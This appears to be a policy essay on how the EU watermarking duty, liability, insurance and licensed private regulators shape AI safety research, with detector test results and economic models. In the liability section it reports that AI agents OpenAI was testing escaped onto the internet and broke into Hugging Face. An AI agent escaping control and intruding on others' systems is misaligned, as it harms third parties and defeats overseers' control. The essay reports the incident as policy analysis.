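A technology-forcing rule demands something existing technology can't do, or does badly, so that companies have to improve the technology. The classic example is the US Clean Air Act of 1970, which required carmakers to cut the main exhaust pollutants from new cars by 90 per cent within about five years. The carmakers insisted this was impossible, and the government gave them more time. But by 1975 most new American cars had catalytic converters, as David Gerard and Lester Lave describe in *Implementing technology-forcing policies* (2005).

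Article 50 puts much less pressure on companies. It has no equivalent of the 90 per cent figure, and the words "as far as this is technically feasible" excuse companies from doing what nobody can do yet. This is fair, but it gives them less reason to work on making it possible.

The marking duty may do more to encourage research at small suppliers than at the large AI companies it mainly concerns. Suppose a much more durable watermark would cost €10 million to develop and €1 million a year to run. An AI company that develops it shows that it is feasible, so the authorities may start to expect it from everyone. The company has then spent €10 million to raise its own running costs, while a rival that did nothing keeps its cheaper watermark until the authorities act. A specialist that sells marking to other companies has a better reason to invest. If 100 services each pay it €200,000 a year,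 its sales match the development cost in six months. A few such specialists, including Trufo and KeeeX, have signed the code.

### How well marks work outside the laboratory

Image watermarks work very well until someone edits the image. In July 2026 Reuters tested Meta's new detector on 40 images from Meta's generator, according to The Indian Express' *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own*. The detector recognised all 40 originals but missed 55 per cent of them after one common, fairly heavy edit. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy editing can destroy the signal. The test was small and covered only one generator, but people make this kind of edit every day for innocent reasons.

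Detectors can also report watermarks that aren't there. Google opened its SynthID detector to the public in October 2026. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact found that the detector labelled five politicians' photos as made or edited with Google AI, although the people who posted them said they hadn't used AI. In a photo of an MP's guide dog, the tool located the watermark in a patch of grass. Google changed all five results to "Unsure" within days. Full Fact can't rule out that a minor edit was made automatically, and it still considers the tool invaluable.

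Google explained that people are more likely to meet false alarms if they check images they have no reason to suspect. For example, suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of marked AI images and wrongly flags one real image in 1,000. A fact-checker who tests 1,000 suspicious images, half of them marked AI images, will get 450 correct flags and probably no false ones. A newsroom that scans 100,000 ordinary images, of which 100 are marked AI images, will get 90 correct flags and about 100 false ones. Google could reduce false alarms by requiring a stronger signal, but the detector would then miss more watermarks weakened by editing.

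Marks are much harder to detect in text. Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two freely downloadable models, with the detector set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of unmarked texts. The detector caught 39 per cent of marked passages of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, and 56 to 59 per cent of passages twice as long. On computer code, it did little better than chance.

The 200-token result matters because the code's drafters chose 200 tokens as the threshold for watermarking text after discussions with the major AI companies (Uuk, 2026, *The Watermarking Era*). Near that length, a detector like this one would miss three passages in five. The failure on computer code may matter less because the Commission's guidelines exclude computer code from the duty, along with translations and very short outputs such as captions, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood.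 Nemecek and colleagues assume that the duty covers it.

Watermarked text is hard to identify, but most of the public argument was about its quality. When Anthropic announced its text watermark in August, users complained that it would make Claude's answers worse, and some cancelled their subscriptions. Nemecek and colleagues found that the watermark changed the quality of prose no more than running the model a second time would. It reduced the share of correct programs by 3.1 percentage points on one model and had no measurable effect on the other.

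These results may not hold for Claude or Gemini, because Anthropic and Google have not published their settings and a better detector might catch more. Google compared marked and unmarked text across almost 20 million live responses and found no difference in user feedback, but outsiders can't check that result. They also can't check Anthropic's assurance that its watermark doesn't identify users, because a company could secretly give each customer a different key and the text would look the same.

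### Platforms that don't read the marks

A mark doesn't help people scrolling through a feed unless the platform looks for it and shows a label. In early 2026, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, posted more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools on five platforms. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67 per cent. YouTube labelled about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105. Most platforms had improved since Indicator's first audit in October 2025.

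Instagram's owner, Meta, helps to run the coalition behind the C2PA standard, so it knows the technology. Platforms miss some AI-generated images partly because companies write and read different records. According to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, Instagram recognised some images from Meta's generator that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed, because those platforms did not check the field in which Meta had recorded the images' origin.

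TikTok says it has put AI labels on more than 3 billion videos. Without knowing how many AI-generated videos it missed, nobody can tell whether that is a good result.

Origin records are also too rare for a missing one to be a good reason to suspect an image. In mid-2026, IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* found them in 15 of 6,845 sampled images (0.22 per cent). If cameras and news agencies used them routinely, a missing record would be a stronger reason for suspicion.

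Article 50 does little about this, since it doesn't require platforms to read marks on other people's posts. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce risks to society, which could include labelling deepfakes, but it leaves them more choice about how. Suppose that 80 per cent of AI images carry a mark, 70 per cent of those marks survive until someone posts the image, and platforms label half of the images with surviving marks. Viewers would then see a label on 28 per cent of AI images. If platforms read every surviving mark and labelled the image, that figure would double without any new research.

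Detectors that need no mark could cover some of the rest, but recent tests are not encouraging. The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) found that such tools were better at recognising real images than fakes. Most of them failed to detect AI alterations to real photos, including one that the White House had posted of a woman under arrest. In an audit by the company NewsGuard, by contrast, three of five tools often mistook real images for fakes (IDMO's *Audit*). The two tests presumably used different tools and images, but a journalist checking one photo with one tool cannot know which kind of mistake to expect.

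### Compliance so far, and what the duty has added

In early 2025, before the duty applied, Rijsbosch and colleagues tested 50 widely used image generators and found a machine-readable mark in the output of 19 (38 per cent). The most common type was metadata, which is easily lost. Eight of the ten companies that used their own models added marks, while most small apps built on other companies' models did not. Nine services put a visible label on images, but users could turn it off in five of them, so only four (8 per cent of those tested) had a label that users could not turn off.

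The best count since the law took effect is an August 2026 review of detection tools at 13 large providers by Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS. Seven providers seemed to have no public detection tool, and only one of the other six had a tool that recognised every test image from its own generator. This was a poor start, but existing systems still had until December to comply with the EU's rule. A count from early 2027 would be fairer, especially if it included small apps. Those may be the hardest to police, since only 3 of the 40 services outside the open-source platform Hugging Face in the 2025 sample had a provider based in the EU.

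The duty has changed what some companies do. Anthropic said it was adding its watermark to comply with the AI Act. Meta and Google have opened detectors to the public, and Google's detector also recognises marked content from OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao. These changes can't be attributed to the EU alone, because a Californian law that requires large providers to offer detectors took effect on the same day.

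New research that the duty caused is much harder to find. Google was already watermarking text from Gemini in 2024 and had published the method that Anthropic later adapted. OpenAI had built a text watermark by 2024 but decided not to release it, partly because it was too easy to defeat and might be unfair to people who rely on AI to write in a second language. Nobody appears to have compared research spending, patents or investment in marking before and after the EU adopted the law.

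So far the duty seems to have done more to spread existing marking methods than to produce new ones. Wider use is still valuable, since the Singapore research agenda identifies poor adoption by developers as the biggest barrier in this field. Customers often prefer unmarked content, and Uuk cites evidence that people engage less with media once they know AI made it. A company may therefore lose business if it marks its output and its competitors don't, just as a careful DNA supplier can. A rule that applies to every company removes much of that disadvantage.

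### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

An earlier attempt used a competition and did not involve marks. In 2019 Facebook, Microsoft, Amazon and the Partnership on AI launched the Deepfake Detection Challenge, which offered $1 million in prizes for software that could tell real videos from fakes. Facebook hired more than 3,400 actors and made over 100,000 clips for entrants to train on. Most were fakes in which software had swapped one person's face for another's. The contest ended in 2020, after 2,114 participants had submitted more than 35,000 models.

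*The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020), by Brian Dolhansky and colleagues, describes a contest to detect deepfake videos. The best model on the public test was right 82.56 per cent of the time. The organisers then ran the entries on 10,000 previously unseen videos, some of them from the internet. The ranking changed considerably, and the winner, a model by Selim Seferbekov, averaged 65.18 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

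The organisers deserve credit for the hidden test. Without it, they would have announced that their detector was more than 80% accurate, and newsrooms might have trusted it.

Later tests confirmed the problem. In *Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds* (2022), Matthew Groh, Ziv Epstein and colleagues showed videos from the contest to more than 15,000 people. Ordinary viewers were about as accurate as the leading model. People who could see the model's answer did better than either alone, but its wrong answers often misled them. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), Nuria Chandra and colleagues collected fakes that were circulating on social media in 2024. Open-source detectors scored 45 to 50 per cent lower on these than on older test collections, by the standard measure of how well a detector separates real from fake. Commercial detectors did better, but not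 as well as human forensic experts.

The prize drew many entries and produced a large public dataset, and the winners published their code. It did not produce a lasting detector, because the people who make fakes kept improving their methods after the contest ended. Detecting a watermark is easier because the detector looks for a known signal and doesn't have to keep up with every change in how fakes look. But whoever runs the generator has to cooperate, and a prize can't compel them to.

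### What sulphur rules imply for watermarks

The best evidence on how the form of a rule directs research comes from power stations. In *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (2003), David Popp studied patents for scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from smoke, and how well scrubbers performed at US plants. Before 1990, new coal plants had to install scrubbers that removed 90 per cent of the sulphur dioxide. A plant gained nothing from removing 95 per cent, so inventors made scrubbers cheaper to run but no better at cleaning smoke. The 1990 law introduced tradable permits, which made every extra tonne removed worth money, and inventors then made scrubbers that removed more.

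Inventors had patented more scrubber technology under the old rule, so anyone who judged the two laws by patent counts would have preferred the one that did less to make scrubbers cleaner.

Article 50 looks more like the old rule. As with a fixed passing score for DNA screening software, a company gains little from exceeding the minimum. Customers care whether the mark is cheap and impossible to notice, so a company has more reason to work on those qualities than on making the mark survive more edits. The code strengthens this incentive by treating a fixed set of measures as sufficient, though it also gives signatories certainty, which is useful in a new field.

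Tradable permits would not work here because nobody can measure how many unmarked fakes a service has released, whereas a power station can measure its sulphur emissions. The authorities could instead test each service twice a year by applying a secret set of ordinary edits to its content, then publish the share that remains detectable and the rate of false alarms. They need both figures because a company can improve either one by worsening the other. They could then require a higher score every two years, or inspect the best performers less often.

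This would require information that companies now keep to themselves. Nemecek and colleagues want companies to release matching samples with and without a watermark, disclose their settings, and provide detectors that give a score as well as a verdict. They also want accredited auditors and an agreed test. Their main aim is to settle arguments about trust, but the EU could also use the same information to replace the phrase "technically feasible" with a number.

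### Small companies and open models

Rules can also reduce innovation. French companies take on many extra labour obligations when they reach 50 employees. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen found that companies just below that size were noticeably less likely to innovate. These companies also responded less when demand for their products grew, apparently because success would have pushed them to 50 employees. The economists estimate that the rules lowered economy-wide innovation by more than 5 per cent, with the loss almost entirely in small improvements rather than radical inventions.

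Popp measured what inventors worked on, and Aghion and colleagues measured how much companies innovated, so their findings don't conflict. A marking duty could lead to better watermarks while slightly reducing other kinds of innovation at the same companies. The French result is not a direct forecast of the duty's effects, because nobody designed those labour rules to encourage research.

Article 50 avoids one part of the French problem because it applies to companies of every size and so doesn't penalise growth at a particular point. The Californian law has a threshold of 1 million monthly users, though few start-ups would limit their growth to avoid building a detector. But a rule without a threshold burdens the smallest companies heavily. If watermarks, signed records and a public detector cost €60,000 a year, that is 6 per cent of revenue for a company that earns €1 million and 0.006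 per cent for one that earns €1 billion.

The code is less demanding for small companies. About half of the first 190 signatories were small and recently founded, so many such companies evidently think they can comply. That figure doesn't include companies that gave up on a product or kept it out of Europe. The cheapest help would be free, well-maintained marking and detection software, which a government could fund once for everyone.

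Open models, which anyone can download and run, remain a problem even with free software. Article 50 of the AI Act covers open-source systems, but the marking duty applies to finished systems, such as apps, and not to the models inside them. The duty therefore falls on a two-person company that builds an app on an open model, but not directly on a developer that publishes only the model.

In practice, watermarking supplied with a model often doesn't carry over to the services built on it. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs supplied watermarking software with some of their open image models. But when Rijsbosch and colleagues tested services built on these companies' models, they found no mark in images from many of them. They also found none in images from any of the five popular open models they tried through Hugging Face's own test page.

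No developer can guarantee that everything an open model produces will be marked once other people can change the model on their own computers. An EU rule that held developers responsible for this would come close to a ban on releasing open image models, which many small companies and researchers depend on, and it would not affect copies people have already downloaded. A better target for research is a mark that the model learns in training, so that ordinary copies produce it without extra software. Meta has worked with outside researchers on marks of this kind. A developer that gives its model away has little financial incentive to perfect them, so this work probably needs grant funding as well as regulation.

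## Liability and insurance as incentives for safety research

The EU's marking duty requires AI companies to take specific steps before any harm occurs. Liability applies after harm occurs and lets each company decide how to prevent it. In December 2026, three members of the US Congress published a draft law, the SAFE AI Act, that would make AI developers liable for certain harms their models cause to outsiders.

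### When liability makes research worth paying for

A developer that must pay for accidents gains from research that prevents them. It should fund a project if

*R* < *t* × (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *D*

where *R* is the cost of the research, *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the chances of an accident without and with it, *D* is the damage, and *t* is the chance that the victims can trace the harm to the developer and win in court. If *D* is more than the developer owns, its total assets take the place of *D*, because a bankrupt company can't pay the rest.

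Suppose an accident would do $5 billion of damage, and research costing $20 million would cut its probability from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. The research would reduce society's expected losses from the accident by $50 million, so it is worth doing.

| Developer | Most it can pay | Chance that victims trace the harm and win | Expected saving | Does it fund the research? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, harm easy to trace | $5 billion | 100% | $50 million | Yes |
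| Assets of $1 billion, harm easy to trace | $1 billion | 100% | $10 million | No |
| Rich, harm hard to trace | $5 billion | 30% | $15 million | No |

The limit on assets is especially bad for resilience research, much of which makes accidents less damaging instead of less likely. If the $20 million paid for a faster way to restore hacked systems, and this cut the damage from $5 billion to $2 billion, society would gain $60 million on average. The developer with $1 billion would gain nothing, since an accident of either size would bankrupt it.

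Liability also leaves part of the spillover problem unsolved. If five developers each cause a fifth of the losses, a tool that prevents half of everyone's accidents gives each developer only a fifth of the total savings. Each developer therefore has the strongest incentive to fund research on its own product, which is often research on the model itself rather than resilience research as defined here.

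### What the SAFE AI Act would do

Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline of the act on 19 November 2026. The text followed on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A third party is someone other than the developer and its customer.

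A rule like the one in the draft might benefit third parties harmed by AI tests. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face (Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026)). Hugging Face, which had not agreed to any test, contained the breach. If it had suffered large losses, such a rule could have given it a clear claim against OpenAI.

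Because of the word "unintended", the rule would probably not apply when a criminal asks a model for a fraudulent email and gets one, since the model has done what its user intended. The rule would give developers a reason to keep their agents under control, but much less reason to help society cope with deliberate misuse.

Liability is only one part of SAFE. In the press release *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors emphasise safety requirements, incident reports, fines and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Two other bills on advanced AI were before Congress in early December. Hashim and colleagues compare the three bills and describe a liability rule only in SAFE.

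| Bill | Main requirement | Who tests the models | New liability to third parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Models must meet safety standards set by the government | Government evaluators inside the companies | Yes, for unintended actions |
| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before release | Independent verification organisations | None reported |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Evaluations, with no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations | None reported |

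All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. But a regulator that looks for disasters may miss smaller harms. The July version of the FRONTIER Act defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage (Office of Rep. Trahan's *The Frontier Act* (2026)). If an AI agent cost a hospital $5 million, the loss would be far below that threshold, but a liability rule can cover harm of any size.

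On 4 December the SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which improves the bill's chances. But President Trump has resisted anything that could slow the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

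### The arguments over liability

People who agree on little else about AI support liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, want to hold developers financially responsible, but they think existing law would do this better than new rules. Legal experts doubt existing law is strong enough, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). Few precedents establish how careful a developer has to be, or how to divide blame between the developer and the business that uses its model.

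Under negligence law, a victim has to show that the company was careless, which is difficult when only the company knows how it trained and tested the model. Strict liability requires the victim to show only that the product caused the harm. It also gives developers a reason to look for precautions that courts would not yet expect, which makes it the better rule for encouraging research.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has written a model bill with a strict liability rule. The bill would void contracts that make customers cover a frontier developer's losses, and it would exempt those customers, along with universities and companies that supply infrastructure. For five years, the developer of an open model would be strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophic harm from any version of it.

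Opponents say that strict liability would discourage innovation. During a 2024 debate over a California bill, the Institute for Law & AI replied that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause, so a system that does more good than harm should still be worth building.

This reply is incomplete, because developers don't capture all the benefits of their products. Suppose a model brings society $10 billion in benefits and causes $2 billion of harm, and its developer earns $1 billion. Society is $8 billion better off with the model, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $1 billion, so it would withdraw the model. The objection is therefore most serious for products with large spillovers, such as free models that many researchers use, and weaker when a company charges its customers most of what its product is worth to them.

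Some politicians have proposed reducing developers' liability instead. In 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed shielding developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed how they trained their models (VentureBeat (2025)). The disclosures might give researchers useful information, but the shield would give developers less reason to act on it themselves.

### Evidence from other industries

In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared American manufacturers in the 1980s that faced different liability costs. At the average level of those costs, liability increased research spending relative to sales by 15 per cent, but at very high levels it reduced it. The increase was mainly in research on products rather than manufacturing processes, which fits the idea that companies were trying to avoid lawsuits over dangerous designs.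 But companies that face more lawsuits differ in other ways too, and the study couldn't show how much of the extra research concerned safety.

To get closer to cause and effect, Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied American states that limited how much patients could win from doctors and hospitals. In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), they compared changes in medical device patenting in these states with changes in states that had kept their laws the same. Patenting fell by around 14 per cent after the reforms, and most in the fields of medicine where patients sued most often. The likely reason is that doctors who fear lawsuits will pay for devices that make treatment safer, and inventors respond to that demand.

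This result may be more relevant to resilience research than the one about manufacturers, because the doctors were liable but other companies did the research. If a hospital or bank has to pay when an AI-assisted attack harms its patients or customers, it has a reason to buy better defences, and security companies have a reason to develop them. Since October 2024, for example, UK banks have generally had to reimburse customers who are tricked into sending money to criminals, up to £85,000 per claim. Putting liability on the organisations that can defend themselves also means nobody has to find out which model wrote the fraudulent message.

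Galasso and Luo also found a case in which liability greatly reduced innovation. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), they studied medical implants in the US. A company called Vitek had sold jaw implants containing Teflon. The implants failed, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the Teflon, worth only a few cents per implant. DuPont and other large companies stopped supplying materials for permanent implants. Patenting of implants fell by more than a third compared with other medical devices, but patenting of the materials themselves did not change significantly. In 1998 Congress passed a law that protected most suppliers of implant materials.

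DuPont could do little to make the implants safer and earned almost nothing from them, so it made sense to leave the market. Vaccine makers faced a similar choice in the 1980s. By the end of 1984, two of the three companies selling the whooping cough vaccine in the US had stopped. Congress responded by creating a fund that compensates injured children without a lawsuit. A vaccine tax pays for the fund and is now 75 cents for each disease a dose prevents.

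These cases suggest that liability works best when the company can change the design, earns enough to cover the likely claims, and faces costs that are noticeable but not ruinous. A frontier developer that sells access to an agent and can update it every week fits this description fairly well. A small laboratory that publishes a free model is more like DuPont, because it earns nothing from each copy and can't control what people do with it. Five years of strict liability could lead it to stop publishing. The Future of Life Institute's exemption for infrastructure companies resembles the protection Congress gave to the suppliers of implant materials.

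### What insurers could add

A developer that buys liability insurance passes some of its risk to the insurer, which then has its own reasons to study that risk. An insurer that can tell which customers are careful can charge them less, and it can refuse to cover anyone who skips a basic precaution. The developer then benefits from the precaution immediately, through a lower premium, even if no accident would have happened for years.

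Insurers have also paid for research. American fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and its model codes still shape building rules. Car insurers have funded crash tests through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, founded in 1959. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) gives both examples and argues that insurance often regulates new technology before legislators do.

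Insurers have reason to fund research on preventing fires and car crashes because they cover a great many of them. If an insurer has promised to pay a single AI developer up to $50 million, research that cuts the chance of a large accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent saves it $500,000 on average, so it won't spend $20 million on that research. With similar policies for 1,000 companies, it would save $500 million on average, and the research would pay for itself with only 40.

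These incentives depend on liability. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a comment on proposals for California, points out that companies have no reason to insure against harm they don't expect to pay for. Requiring them to buy insurance wouldn't help much, because the premiums would reflect the few claims victims could win rather than the harm itself.

### Insurers' retreat from AI

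Most business insurance policies don't mention AI, so people generally assume that they cover it, but insurers have started to exclude it. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The clauses define generative AI as any trained system that can create content or responses, including text, images and code (Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*). That would include almost every chatbot and coding agent. Berkley went further with what it calls an "absolute" AI exclusion (Jones Day 2026).

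More than 60 insurers applied to use AI exclusions in 2026, and state officials approved over 80 per cent of such requests, according to CSIS. Insurers may not use every exclusion they are allowed, so the number of businesses that lose cover will become clear only as policies are renewed. Cyber insurance has changed less so far. Stewarts, a British law firm, expects that a typical policy may still pay the victim of an attack by a rogue AI agent. The company that ran the agent may find it harder to claim, because its own cyber policy doesn't automatically cover attacks on other people, and professional liability cover usually requires someone to allege that the company did something wrong.

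Insurers have good reasons to be cautious about covering AI. They have little data on how often it causes losses or how large those losses can get, and they can't see how customers use it. Thousands of businesses also rely on the same few models. Insurers can plan for house fires because most happen separately, but one faulty update to a popular model could cause losses at every business that uses it at the same time.

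A few insurers do offer cover for AI. In June 2026 CFC explicitly added it to seven types of policy. Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself, and underwriters at Beazley ask customers how they manage AI. Scrutiny like this could reward safety research, but the policies are small, with limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer. Even OpenAI reportedly has only about $300 million of cover, about a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle claims over pirated books.

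### Whether cyber insurance improved security

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent, since insurers have sold it for over 20 years against a threat that also changes quickly. Its record is mixed at best. Sasha Romanosky and colleagues examined more than 200 American policy filings in *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (2019). Some insurers charged nearly everyone a flat rate, while others adjusted prices for security practices. The insurers' questionnaires paid little attention to customers' technology. A company with much better defences than its competitors might therefore save little on its premium.

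In *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge* (2021), Jamie MacColl, Jason Nurse and James Sullivan concluded that insurance had done less to improve security than governments and businesses had hoped. Their study, for the British defence institute RUSI, relied heavily on interviews, so it could not measure how many attacks insurance prevented. After losses from ransomware (attacks that lock a victim's files until it pays) rose sharply around 2020, many insurers began to insist on a second proof of identity at login. This probably improved security by spreading an existing precaution, but it is not evidence that insurers led anyone to invent a better one.

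CSIS claims that underwriters determined companies' security practices but never developed a way to verify them. Both claims can be true only if the underwriters' requirements were mostly promises that companies made on a form. An insurer of AI agents would need independent tests of what those agents do, and researchers can produce better tests. CSIS also wants a national database of AI incidents, which would give insurers and researchers some of the figures they lack.

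### An insurer owned by the AI companies

AI developers could also insure one another. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer that would set standards, investigate its members' accidents and pool safety research. Its members would own it, so each would lose money if another was careless. Pooling would also solve the problem of the five developers described earlier, because research that costs $20 million and saves each of them $10 million becomes worth funding when they split the cost and pay $4 million each.

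The proposal is promising for shared research, but less so for covering catastrophes. So few companies build frontier models that one huge loss could empty the fund, and the members might agree on lenient standards. Dattani and Kvist co-founded a company that insures AI agents, so they have a commercial interest in this market.

### Licensed private regulators

Even a well-run insurer has a financial reason to prevent only the harm it might have to pay for. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a way to create demand for safety testing that doesn't depend on lawsuits. The government would set target outcomes, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents, and license private companies to achieve them. Every AI developer would have to hire one of these private regulators and follow its rules. The government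 would check the regulators' results and could revoke their licences.

The private regulators would compete for customers. One that invented a faster or cheaper way to test an agent could charge less or attract more developers, so it would have a reason to fund research on assurance. If 20 developers each paid $5 million a year and the regulators spent a tenth of that on research, they would spend $10 million a year, about twice the first phase of the UK's systemic safety grants. Some of this work, such as developing tools that monitor agents from outside the model, would count as resilience research.

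But a developer might prefer a regulator that finds nothing wrong. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment on this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors routinely reported levels just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. For a randomly chosen group among 473 factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

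Hadfield and Clark's proposal relies on the government to catch lenient regulators, which is harder with AI than with air pollution. An inspector can measure a chimney's emissions again the next day, but a disaster expected once in 20 years leaves almost nothing to measure, so the government would have to judge regulators by their methods or by smaller incidents. Assigning regulators at random, as in Gujarat, would make them more honest, but it would also remove most of the competition that is supposed to fund research. As a compromise, developers could choose their regulator while the government pays for surprise repeat tests and publishes the results.

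Parts of this market may soon exist. The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills both rely on independent organisations to assess AI developers, and the FRONTIER Act would license those organisations. The White House's AI task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Hashim and colleagues. This deadline gives auditors paying customers within weeks, but little time to develop better tests before they start.
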